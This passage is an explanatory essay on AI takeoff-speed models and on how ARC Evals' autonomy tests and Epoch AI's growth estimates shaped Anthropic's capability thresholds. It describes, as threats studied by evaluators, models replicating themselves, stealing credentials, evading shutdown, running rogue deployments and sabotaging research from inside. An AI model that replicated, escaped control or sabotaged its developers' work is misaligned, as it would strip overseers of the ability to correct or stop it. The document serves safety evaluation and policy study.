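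**The gap between 20% and 100%.** Davidson guessed that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He considered anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence for this number is indirect:

- OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times the computation of GPT-2. From using both, Davidson guessed that two more jumps of this size might cross the gap, which makes about five orders of magnitude.
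- Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extended far beyond the data, this makes a brain ten times larger worth about 120 points, which he thought enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training computation, so this suggests two orders of magnitude.
- Jobs are hard to automate in part because their tasks depend on one another. An AI good enough to take over a fifth of the work without much reorganisation may be nearly good enough to take over all of it, which narrows the gap.
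- Some tasks may require training in which the model works for months on each example instead of seconds. This would widen the gap to more than five orders of magnitude.

The IQ argument treats intelligence as a single scale on which a machine moves past people. Davidson himself objected that AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it could automate a fifth of the economy long before it could do the rest. He noted that people have automated most of the cognitive work of 1700, when most workers farmed, with machines that were far from having general ability.

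**Rising investment.** Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent. Davidson expected spending to rise quickly after a "wake-up" to AI's economic value. He guessed that world spending on AI chips would double about every three years, and that the share of chips in the largest run would roughly triple each year until it reached a limit. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of computation per dollar, and that each doubling of cumulative software research brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Later modellers argued over this second figure, called *r*. Together, these trends would increase effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once the share of chips stopped growing.

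**AI labour in research.** As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including those in hardware and software research. Davidson adapted the economists' equation to model this. If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks and people move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). If AI also does an unlimited amount of its own tasks, the factor can reach 1/(1 − *x*)³, on his best guess of how well tasks substitute for one another. Automating a fifth of the work multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the upper figure would equal the lower one. The model also includes some work that neither people nor AI can do, such as running machinery. In software research, chips do this work by running experiments, and they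 can become a compute bottleneck.

In Davidson's model, faster research raises effective compute, which raises the share of tasks AI can do, which speeds up research further. AI also increases GDP, and therefore the money available for training runs.

### A simplified run

To illustrate this feedback with round numbers, suppose that the gap is four orders of magnitude and that each one adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. Suppose also that human effort alone covers half an order of magnitude a year, and that AI speeds progress up by the lower factor, 1/(1 − *x*). At 20% automation, progress is 1.25 times as fast as with human effort alone, and at 40% it is about 1.7 times as fast.

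| Share of tasks AI can do | Years with human effort alone | Years with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 40% to 60% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 8 | 3.2 |

Feedback shortens this takeoff by a factor of 2.5, and the first stage takes up more than two fifths of the shortened takeoff. Davidson did a similar calculation and noted that it closely matched his full simulations, in which automation cut the best-guess takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. The simplified run overstates the speed of progress near the end, because its formula makes progress infinitely fast as the last task disappears. It also speeds up spending along with research, although AI researchers do not directly make their employer richer. The full model handles both more carefully, which is one reason its takeoff is longer.

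### The median, the range and what moves them

Davidson's best guesses for every input give a takeoff of about 5 years. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the researchers also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. They threw out draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Open Philanthropy reported a median takeoff of 2.9 years in the remaining simulations. One in ten took less than 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5 (the text gives 11 in one place). The median is shorter than the best-guess result partly because the remaining draws had a narrower typical gap, of 3.3 orders of magnitude, and partly because the simulations allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. Each factor shortens the median by about a year.

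Davidson then adjusted the results for what the model omits, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. He put the chance of a takeoff in under three months at 10%, under a year at 25%, under three years at 50% and under ten years at 80%. He warned that these numbers were "not robust", meaning he might well find them unreasonable later.

The training requirement had the largest effect on the result, followed by the size of the gap. The next largest effects came from the penalty for running research in parallel (twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress), the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. Changing the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations cut the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Davidson included this version because many people thought 10³⁶ was too high.

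If full automation requires less compute, takeoff is shorter because there is less room for a gap between partial and full automation. For example, if today's models are only six orders of magnitude short of full automation, the gap can't be seven. If the requirement is fixed, narrowing the gap also shortens takeoff, but it delays full automation because useful AI researchers arrive later and have less time to speed up the remaining progress. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years this way delayed full automation by three years.

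One reason to watch AI research in Davidson's model is that he expected it to be automated before the rest of the economy. There is plenty of code to train on, the research involves little physical work, and AI researchers know their own tasks best and face few regulators or customers when they automate them. By the time AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, he thought it might be doing 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research and speeding up the field by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. After full automation, he expected superintelligence within a year unless people chose to go more slowly.

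### Criticisms and replies

Yudkowsky and others who expect an abrupt takeoff can object that the model assumes the answer, because ability in it rises smoothly with effective compute. Davidson put about 6% on a substantial jump near the human level, meaning one that skips more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. He had a better answer to the idea that smooth progress must be slow, putting about 15% on a takeoff of less than a year even without jumps. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten, compared the model with the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one beside it but nobody would want to ski down. Davidson thus accepted much of Christiano's argument for continuity but did not think it should reassure people.

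Economists worry mainly about the tasks left over after most have been automated. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the work of Aghion and colleagues to argue that automating most of the steps in producing ideas has a very different effect from automating all of them. Davidson once gave this argument more weight, but he came to think that AI able to do 90% of tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much money that the remaining 10% would soon be automated too. On his formula, 90% automation makes research at least ten times as fast. This answers economists who think the last tasks will never be automated, but does little to answer those who think the tasks are hard for reasons that faster work on everything else won't solve.

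Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, who both commented on Davidson's draft, were also cautious about the economic effects. They studied whether AI could cause explosive growth, and Discover Magazine's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* quotes their conclusion that it seems plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. The question remains open in economics. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) described AI as in one sense the latest general-purpose technology after electricity and semiconductors, but allowed that automating intelligence might have broader effects than either.

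Others thought the timescales were too short. Trent Kannegieter published five independent arguments for longer median timelines, with Davidson's encouragement. Davidson himself noted that the model omits some things that would slow takeoff, such as the time needed to deploy AI and to move displaced researchers to other work. It also omits the supply of good training data, which was not doubling every one to three years as the other inputs were. He lengthened his estimates by about 30% to allow for these omissions, though he expected few delays within AI research itself.

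The history of game-playing programs is harder to reconcile with his numbers. AI took decades to get from amateur to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, so a forecast that it will pass people at nearly all paid work in under ten years needs a special explanation. Davidson's explanations were that investment had grown more slowly in those fields, that AI was not helping with the research, that the older methods improved more slowly than machine learning, and that the range from amateur to champion is much wider than the range among people paid to play. These are reasonable distinctions, but the model does not settle the matter, which he called "a very important topic for further investigation".

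The model's greatest weakness is that its two most influential inputs are guesses. The gap could be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10 to 100 million, and there is evidence for both smaller and larger values. Running 10,000 simulations shows what follows from this uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. The model's more lasting contribution is to show that it would help to measure how quickly software improves with research effort and how much of AI research AI can already do.

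### "Situational Awareness"

Reading Davidson's report took some patience with economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also commented on the draft, wrote for a much wider audience. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays available free online. He argued that AI could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027, and that a company could then run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of such researchers and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

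Aschenbrenner took algorithmic efficiency to improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a decade's progress is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. That is ten times Davidson's best guess for the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Aschenbrenner took the argument that Good began and Davidson quantified and added a near date, a concrete picture of the automated researcher, and an appeal to governments to treat the matter as one of national security. Davidson's simulations had put the median year for full automation of cognitive work at 2043.

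Aschenbrenner's essays came too late to have introduced the danger of automated AI research to the companies, although Anthropic added its threshold for AI research four months after they appeared. OpenAI had written about an intelligence explosion in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had listed machine learning research as a category in May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner published. The essays may have made the danger easier to explain to outsiders.

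### People and money

The best record of contact between the modellers and the people around AI policy is Davidson's list of acknowledgements. On Open Philanthropy's page, he credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, with introducing many of the core ideas, and thanks Christiano, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky for feedback. They therefore knew the argument by early 2023, before any company had published a safety framework. This falls short of consultation, the second grade of evidence, because Davidson was the one taking advice, from people who later had some connection with policy.

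Christiano, who had recast the intelligence explosion as a gradual process, founded the Alignment Research Center, as the entry on *Paul Christiano* in a machine-made index of Astral Codex Ten also records. ARC Evals began there before it became METR, and its evaluators went on to test models for early signs of danger. A believer in gradual takeoff has good reason to want such tests, because he expects weaker and less dangerous systems to come first and give warning. This fit suggests a link between Christiano's view and the tests, but it remains evidence of the fourth grade, shared people.

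Open Philanthropy paid for work on both the model and its subject, employing Davidson and, according to Discover Magazine, funding Epoch. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Epoch coded the model, ran the simulations and built the public website, so agreement between Davidson and Epoch is not independent confirmation. Sharing a funder did not lead everyone to the same view, though, as the caution of Erdil and Besiroglu shows. The ideas also reached professional AI policy researchers through a talk by Davidson that GovAI hosted in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

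Anthropic's October 2024 policy also shares some content with Davidson's work. It scheduled safety tests by the growth of effective compute, the quantity in which Davidson measured his gap. But counting better algorithms as extra computation was already common, and Davidson relied on OpenAI's earlier measurements of algorithmic efficiency. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he wrote that a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to warnings and to do safety work on systems resembling the dangerous ones. Anthropic similarly feared that AI might advance too fast for it to evaluate new risks, but anyone who has to test models on a schedule could arrive at that concern, so this is only resemblance, the weakest grade.

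Karnofsky comes closest to linking Open Philanthropy, the funder, with Anthropic. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and later went to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, where in 2024 he argued for "if-then commitments", in which a company promises particular safeguards if a model shows a particular capability. Capability thresholds follow the same logic. He joined Anthropic in early 2025, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of its founders. These ties gave takeoff research an easy route into the company before 2024, but they are not evidence that anyone there used it. Anthropic had already set the threshold when he joined, so his employment cannot explain the October 2024 text, though it could have influenced later versions.

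## ARC Evals' tests of autonomous replication and Anthropic's first policy

On the opening page of its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its commitments were "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating that framework, which it said had "inspired our approach". These acknowledgments are much better evidence of influence than a shared funder. They also support METR's claim to have introduced the format, because they come from the company that adopted it.

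At the time, ARC Evals was testing whether a model could keep itself running without people, not whether it could do AI research. In its first policy, Anthropic made the same ability one of its triggers for stronger safeguards. It mentioned AI research only in a short list of guesses about a later level.

### Why the first evaluators tested survival

When ARC Evals announced its first public report in August 2023, it described its purpose as giving early warning of dangerous capabilities. It called the report a pilot study of the kind of testing that safe development would need. It already had public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models.

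*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) concerns autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability of a system to acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to new challenges outside the conditions its developers control. These abilities depend on one another because copies need computers, computers cost money, and any system trying to earn money and rent computers will run into obstacles it must adapt to. Adaptation also distinguishes a system capable of ARA from an ordinary computer virus, which spreads by a fixed method and stops once people repair the weakness it uses.

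Most safeguards work only while the developer controls the computers running the model. The developer loses those safeguards if someone steals the weights or the model copies its own weights elsewhere. The danger then depends largely on whether the model can keep itself running. If it can't, it remains a tool that stops when its new owner stops paying for the computers. A negative result on ARA therefore limits the danger from a model acting on its own, even after a theft, and testers don't have to foresee every harm.

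ARC Evals argued that once a system is capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), it may become much harder to put bounds on what else the system can do. For example, a model with its own money and computers could pay for further training after the testers had finished.

A test of research ability would not have given the same assurance, because a model that is bad at research may still be good at something dangerous. It would also have been premature, because a research project is a long chain of steps on a computer, and the agents of 2023 were still failing at short tasks.

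But the ARA test covers only what a model could do alone after leaving the developer's control, not what it could do with access the developer gives it. A model that writes a company's training code doesn't need to earn money or rent a server, so a developer that tested only for ARA could miss automated AI research.

### Four agents and twelve tasks

A language model by itself only produces text, so ARC Evals turned models into agents by connecting them to tools that let them act on a computer. It built four agents from versions of Claude and GPT-4 and gave each one twelve tasks relevant to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The researchers judged each run by whether the agent completed the task, and they noted how far it got when it failed.

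The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. The researchers were more concerned about what their tests could not rule out, because they expected that further training of the same models could produce much more competent agents, even if the training had nothing to do with replication. They also did not think the results gave good assurance about the next generation of models, meaning those with roughly 100 times the effective compute, unless someone also tested those models partway through pretraining.

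The sample was also small, with one attempt at each task, so an agent that succeeded at a task 30% of the time would have a 70% chance of failing the test.

Anthropic's policy, published seven weeks after the study, dealt with each of these weaknesses. Anthropic promised to test models both during and after training, to train them in general computer use before the tests, and to allow ten attempts at every task. It also linked to the study and wrote that it had developed its autonomy tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. The evidence of where the testing method came from therefore includes both citation and consultation, the two strongest grades.

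### The autonomy trigger in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy named two general sources of catastrophic risk. The first was misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a weapon. The second was "autonomy and replication". As models became more capable, they might act independently and spread, and because methods for steering them are imperfect, they might behave in ways that neither their designers nor their users wanted. This could cause a catastrophe even if nobody intended harm. The policy did not list automated AI research as a source of catastrophic risk.

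The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2, partly because ARC Evals had helped test the autonomy of a similar model and found it clearly below the next level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself in the laboratory. Anthropic defined early signs as a 50% aggregate success rate on the tasks listed in the policy's appendix.

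A model crossed Anthropic's threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, but it needed only one success in ten tries to pass a task. Anthropic set the pass mark this low because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that managed a task 10% of the time. Each task was meant to take a competent, though not world-class, expert about two to eight hours. The model could spend up to about $1,000 on computing per try, which Anthropic estimated was roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time.

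Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each try at any task, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails all ten tries at a task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of passing each task. To cross the threshold, it would need to pass three of the five tasks on Anthropic's provisional list, and it has about a 77% chance of doing so.

Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low so that it would have a warning before models became dangerous. It planned to test after every 4× increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, and to place the threshold about 6× in effective compute below the level of real concern. A model that fell just short of the threshold in one test could then grow by 4× before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

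Anthropic described the five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. Three of them involved stealing credentials, breaking into a test server or spreading between test computers. The other two were to retrain an open-source language model to behave differently in a particular situation and to add a feature to a widely used package for building websites. Both are ordinary work at an AI company, and retraining a model is small-scale AI research engineering. The autonomy test therefore already measured some of the skills that Anthropic would later put in a separate category.

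Anthropic wrote that a model that crossed the trigger, and so counted as ASL-3, would be unlikely to persist in the real world or to overcome even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights. It worried instead that a malicious or careless person would steal the model. The thief might use it to make weapons, and there was a small risk that later improvements in post-training would enable the model to survive and spread. Anthropic's main response was to promise security that would make theft by criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely, and theft by governments expensive.

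### Autonomous AI research in the notes on ASL-4

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. Until then it offered "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher", a page of guesses that it warned would probably look little like the final version. It expected ASL-4 to involve one or more of three conditions, and it listed AI research separately from misuse and replication.

Under the heading "Autonomous AI research", Anthropic described a model whose weights would give "a massive boost" to a malicious AI development program that had them. For example, the model might greatly increase the probability that the program could produce systems meeting the other ASL-4 conditions within a given time.

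Anthropic's stated concern in this entry was that a malicious developer could steal the weights. The entry doesn't mention AI improving AI in Anthropic's own laboratory, or progress outrunning safety work, which became the company's first reason for the category in 2024. The condition also doesn't depend on Good's feedback loop. It would hold even if each improvement were smaller than the last, as long as the stolen model gave the thief one large gain. Research ability matters here because it leads to the other two threats, a more dangerous weapon or a model that can replicate.

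A footnote at the start of the policy may help explain this. It limits the policy to catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, and excludes broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. A general acceleration of AI development is hard to fit within that limit, while a stolen model that helps build a weapon fits more easily. This is an inference, since Anthropic did not connect the footnote to its entry on AI research.

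The idea of much greater automation does appear once, at the end of the notes. Anthropic suggested that a system able to "entirely automate scientific research" might belong above ASL-4, but did not say what the danger would be. The levels compare as follows:

| Level | Replication | Research |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 (Claude 2) | No significant risk yet | No condition |
| ASL-3 | Early signs in the laboratory, measured by the task list | No condition |
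| ASL-4 (a guess) | Can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, but focused human effort can still stop it | Its weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI developer |
| Above ASL-4 (a further guess) | Could survive in the long term against concerted human resistance | Could entirely automate scientific research |

Anthropic also sketched the safeguards that ASL-4 might need. Stealing a model should be prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from many employees "and the model itself". Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own.

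Anthropic credited nobody with the entry on AI research. It thanked ARC Evals in connection with the commitments as a whole, so ARC Evals may have contributed to that entry, but the specific acknowledgements concern the tests of autonomy. There is therefore strong evidence that outside evaluators gave Anthropic its autonomy trigger, but only weak evidence that they gave it the idea of a danger from AI research.

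Fear of model theft remained a reason to treat AI research automation as a separate risk category after arguments about speed were added. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes both arguments. It warns that governments might not notice new threats in time to intervene, and that models that are stolen or copy themselves out could go on to improve themselves or other systems. A thief would then no longer need much of a development program, because the model could do that work. The paper treats the arrival of strong autonomous research ability as a natural deadline for security and governance measures.

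### Why the trigger proved too low

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy trigger with a checkpoint and created a full threshold for AI research. Anthropic explained in the new policy's change log that it had chosen the trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these capabilities, at the levels it first considered, would not require ASL-3 safeguards. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically upgrade its safeguards.

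This reasoning is consistent with the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic had already accepted that a model at the trigger probably couldn't survive on its own. The remaining danger was theft, but a thief would gain only a limited amount from a model that could sometimes do work that takes a software engineer an afternoon. Anthropic also thought there was only a small risk that later improvements would make such a model more dangerous.

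The change also suited Anthropic, because it removed one of the triggers for the ASL-3 requirements, which the company had expected in 2023 to be difficult to meet and to become relevant within a year or two. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was moving the threshold as its models came closer to it. But Anthropic still aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It also kept the old level of difficulty, tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and described these tasks as possible precursors of both replication and automated AI research.

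By its 2024 policy, Anthropic was giving AI research automation more prominence than autonomous replication, a reversal of their earlier order. The policy's main text mentioned replication only in brackets, as an example of other capabilities that might deserve similar attention.

### Replication as a threat since 2023

Even before Anthropic made this change, Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, called replication an under-discussed threat and one of his main reasons for worry. He wanted the AI safety community to prioritize a non-proliferation treaty because he thought the world was approaching a point of no return. Openly released models were a large part of the problem, because anyone can download one and nobody can recall it. An open model that gained the ability to replicate would not have to escape first.

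Sceptics replied that rogue models would be poor competitors because they would have to support themselves, fend off people trying to shut them down, and improve as fast as the leading companies with far less computing power. The companies would be running millions of models, some of them perhaps misaligned, on sensitive work that included building better AI. The sceptics also argued that the ARA tests set a low bar, since most people could rent a computer, while the more plausible catastrophes would take expert or superhuman hacking.

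People who still worried about replication argued more narrowly that a rogue model could cause trouble without overtaking the companies. If governments decided to slow AI development after a danger became obvious, they could monitor companies, which have employees and offices, more easily than scattered copies of a model. Even a model of roughly human ability might be hard to eliminate completely, as criminal hacker networks are, though this doesn't show that it could do great damage. Much of the disagreement is about how fast the companies' own systems will improve. Escaped copies would soon fall behind and matter little if progress is very fast, but they would matter more if people manage to slow it.

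ARC Evals, by then called METR, later analysed the threat in detail. According to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of that analysis, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of rogue agents. Even so, it gave low priority to a specific test threshold for the threat and preferred to measure underlying abilities such as adaptation and general autonomy. These positions are compatible because a model needs those abilities to replicate, and measuring them also gives warning of other dangers.

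By late 2025 METR had combined its work on autonomous capabilities and AI R&D automation. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a single line of work that aims to find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

Other researchers have tested self-copying directly. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* covers one such study and quotes an outside expert, O'Reilly. He noted that malware has copied itself for decades, but that as far as he knew, nobody had yet done this in the wild with language models running locally. He also pointed out that the researchers had deliberately placed weaknesses in the servers for the models to find. Such experiments test copying, the oldest and easiest part of ARA. They do not test whether a model could then support itself or survive a serious attempt to remove it.

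A model may be able to spread without copying its weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that could do this by arranging to run on systems that no human directly controls. Anthropic's 2023 task list already included something similar, a self-spreading test program that relied on requests to Anthropic's own servers, so the weights never moved. Securing the weights would not stop such an agent, but the company serving the model could stop it by refusing its requests.

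METR's recent work covers a gap in the original ARA test, the risk from agents running inside the companies. For METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. They assessed whether a "rogue deployment" was possible, meaning a group of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. Such agents would not have to break out or earn money, since they could use computers the company had already given them access to.

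METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

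## Epoch AI's growth estimates and Anthropic's 2024 threshold

In October 2024 Anthropic gave automated AI research its own capability threshold. It defined part of the threshold as a gain of about 1,000× in effective compute within one year and showed its arithmetic in a footnote. Two of the three figures it multiplied link to studies by Epoch AI. Citations are the strongest grade of evidence, but these support only the size of the number. Anthropic cited nobody on why automated research is dangerous.

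### The researcher condition and the acceleration condition

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Anthropic planned to judge the first condition by the model's performance on representative tasks. The company would consider the second met if it observed or projected, for the world's most capable model, as much growth in effective compute in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

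A company could meet one condition without the other. It might have thousands of AI junior researchers and progress no faster than before, because they all had to wait for the same chips. Or its AI tools might double its pace even if no tool could do anyone's whole job. The researcher condition requires the work to be "fully" automated, so a model that wrote all of a junior researcher's code but couldn't tell when an experiment had gone wrong would not meet it.

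The researcher condition is more practical for a safety policy because the company can test a model against it before release. Growth in effective compute becomes visible only over many months, and it depends partly on what competitors do. Anthropic's definition also didn't require AI to have caused the growth, so a rival that suddenly spent far more on chips could in principle have produced the required jump.

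The checkpoint that replaced the 2023 replication trigger was a range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and it was easier to meet than either condition. Anthropic considered a model that fell short of it too weak to have crossed the threshold for AI research, so it did not have to test whether such a model could do a researcher's whole job. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had already replaced the five placeholder tasks from 2023 in its most recent tests, although one reading of the old policy required it to amend the text first.

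Anthropic required at least its ASL-3 security standard for a model over the threshold. It expected to need protection against theft by governments as well, especially if AI development had sped up dramatically. It also expected to need a strong argument about the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

### How Anthropic chose the category

Anthropic said it had picked its categories based on commissioned research reports, discussions with domain experts, input from expert forecasters, public research, internal discussions and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. It didn't name the reports, experts or forecasters.

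The list shows that outsiders contributed, but not who suggested the AI research category. The idea could have come from the forecasters, who might have known Davidson's model. It could just as plausibly have come through the Frontier Model Forum, because its members OpenAI and Google had both written about the danger before October 2024. Anthropic named METR in the same document, but for the general framework rather than this category.

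In 2024 Anthropic set full thresholds for only two dangers, AI research and weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It listed cyberattacks for further investigation, partly because the same abilities might help defenders, and left out persuasion because it thought the subject was not yet well enough understood. Cyberattacks later became one of the most common categories in developers' policies, so Anthropic's choices differed from later common practice.

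### From three growth rates to 1,000×

The footnote estimates how fast effective compute grew in the years before the policy. It separates the growth into three yearly factors:

| Source of growth | Gain per year | Anthropic's support for it |
|---|---|---|
| More computation in the training of frontier models, about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | Link to an Epoch AI study |
| More efficient algorithms for language models | 2.8× | Link to an Epoch AI study |
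| Better post-training | 3× | "Informal estimate" |
| All three together | about 35× | 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 |

Because gains multiply, two years at this rate increase effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×. The rounding matters little, because at 35× a year effective compute reaches 1,000× only about three weeks before the end of the second year. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth into one, which squares the yearly factor. If effective compute grew 70× in a year, twice the usual factor, progress in Anthropic's terms would be only about 20% faster.

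Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as partial automation. Developers would cross that gap in about two years and seven months if effective compute grew 35× a year, and in sixteen months if it grew 1,000× a year. The comparison is rough because Davidson and Anthropic did not measure effective compute in exactly the same way.

### How Epoch AI estimated the two rates

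The figure for computation comes from *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, a study that Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI published in May 2024. Epoch keeps a database of notable AI models and estimates how many arithmetic operations each one took to train. If a developer publishes enough detail, researchers can do this by multiplying the size of the model by the amount of training data it processed, or the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran.

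Sevilla and Roldán then plotted these estimates against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady multiplication appears as a straight line whose slope gives the yearly growth. They looked separately at frontier models, which they defined as those among the ten largest at release. Growth for this group since 2018 was 4.2× a year, slower than in the years before. Their title gives a range because the answer depended on which models and years they included. The newest and largest models also strongly affect the slope, and for several of them Epoch had to infer the computation from indirect evidence because the developers had stopped disclosing it.

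The figure for algorithms comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, also from 2024, by Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and others. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted words in standard collections of text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score had fallen by half about every eight months, or by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

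This second estimate, 2.8× a year, is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. The data were noisy, and predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article is a poor measure of whether a model can do research. The study also covered only pretraining, so Anthropic needed a separate factor for gains from post-training.

That factor of 3× is the weakest of the three. Anthropic gave no source for it, and elsewhere in the same policy Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have a metric for the effect of such improvements. Changing one factor at a time shows how much the 1,000× figure depends on these inputs:

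| Assumption | Growth in a normal year | Growth that would count as two years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figures | 35× | 1,225× |
| Computation grows 5× a year, the top of Epoch's range | 42× | about 1,800× |
| Algorithms halve the computation needed every 14 months | 23× | about 520× |
| Algorithms halve the computation needed every 5 months | 67× | about 4,400× |
| Post-training adds 2× a year instead of 3× | 24× | about 550× |

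Anthropic could remove some of this uncertainty by measuring the new year with the same method as the earlier ones. If the method exaggerated algorithmic gains in both periods, the ratio between the two growth estimates might still be about right. The errors would not cancel in this way if a developer compared its private estimate of this year's growth with a fixed 1,000×.

Epoch's later estimates are somewhat higher. By 2025 it put the growth in computation for the largest language models at about 5× a year since 2020, and the gain from better algorithms at about 3× a year. With Anthropic's factor for post-training, this makes 45× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 45× is only about 7% faster than 35×, so a developer progressing at that rate would still have been far below the threshold. Anthropic had based the definition on the years 2018 to 2024, so faster growth afterwards would count towards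 the threshold without raising it. Anthropic's next revision, in March 2025, repeated the footnote unchanged.

Epoch supplied measurements, but neither study argued that developers should treat faster progress as a danger. Anthropic needed a baseline for "dramatic acceleration", and Epoch had published the best-known one. Anthropic cited no source for setting the threshold at twice the normal rate, and a factor of two is such an obvious choice that it is little evidence of what Anthropic had been reading.

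### Two levels and a different threat

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two, naming the researcher condition AI R&D-4 and the acceleration condition AI R&D-5. These numbers do not match the ASL numbers. AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 security standard, and AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4, the level meant to stop theft by governments.

The split made sense, because a model that can replace one junior employee is much less alarming than one that doubles the pace of the whole field. In 2024 Anthropic had expected to need protection against governments for the whole threshold, but now it expected this only for AI R&D-5. It also dropped a phrase about accountability for the argument on misaligned goals, but it described that argument more fully, saying it would cover the model's capabilities, the evidence on its alignment and the safeguards in place.

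A small amendment to Anthropic's policy in May 2025 shows how the company's view of the danger had changed. Anthropic was explaining why its ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. According to the policy's change history, it reasoned that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally did not depend on theft of the weights. The company was mainly worried that AI systems would sabotage its work from inside. Twenty months earlier, in its 2023 notes, it had treated automated research as dangerous because a malicious developer might steal the model.

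This change supports the view that the category gradually acquired its present meaning. It also made the security standard easier to meet, as Anthropic's move from trigger to checkpoint had done the year before. Both changes may still have been right, because someone who steals a model gains less from a junior researcher's skills than from a bomb-maker's, while a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to tamper with that research.

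### The rewrite of February 2026

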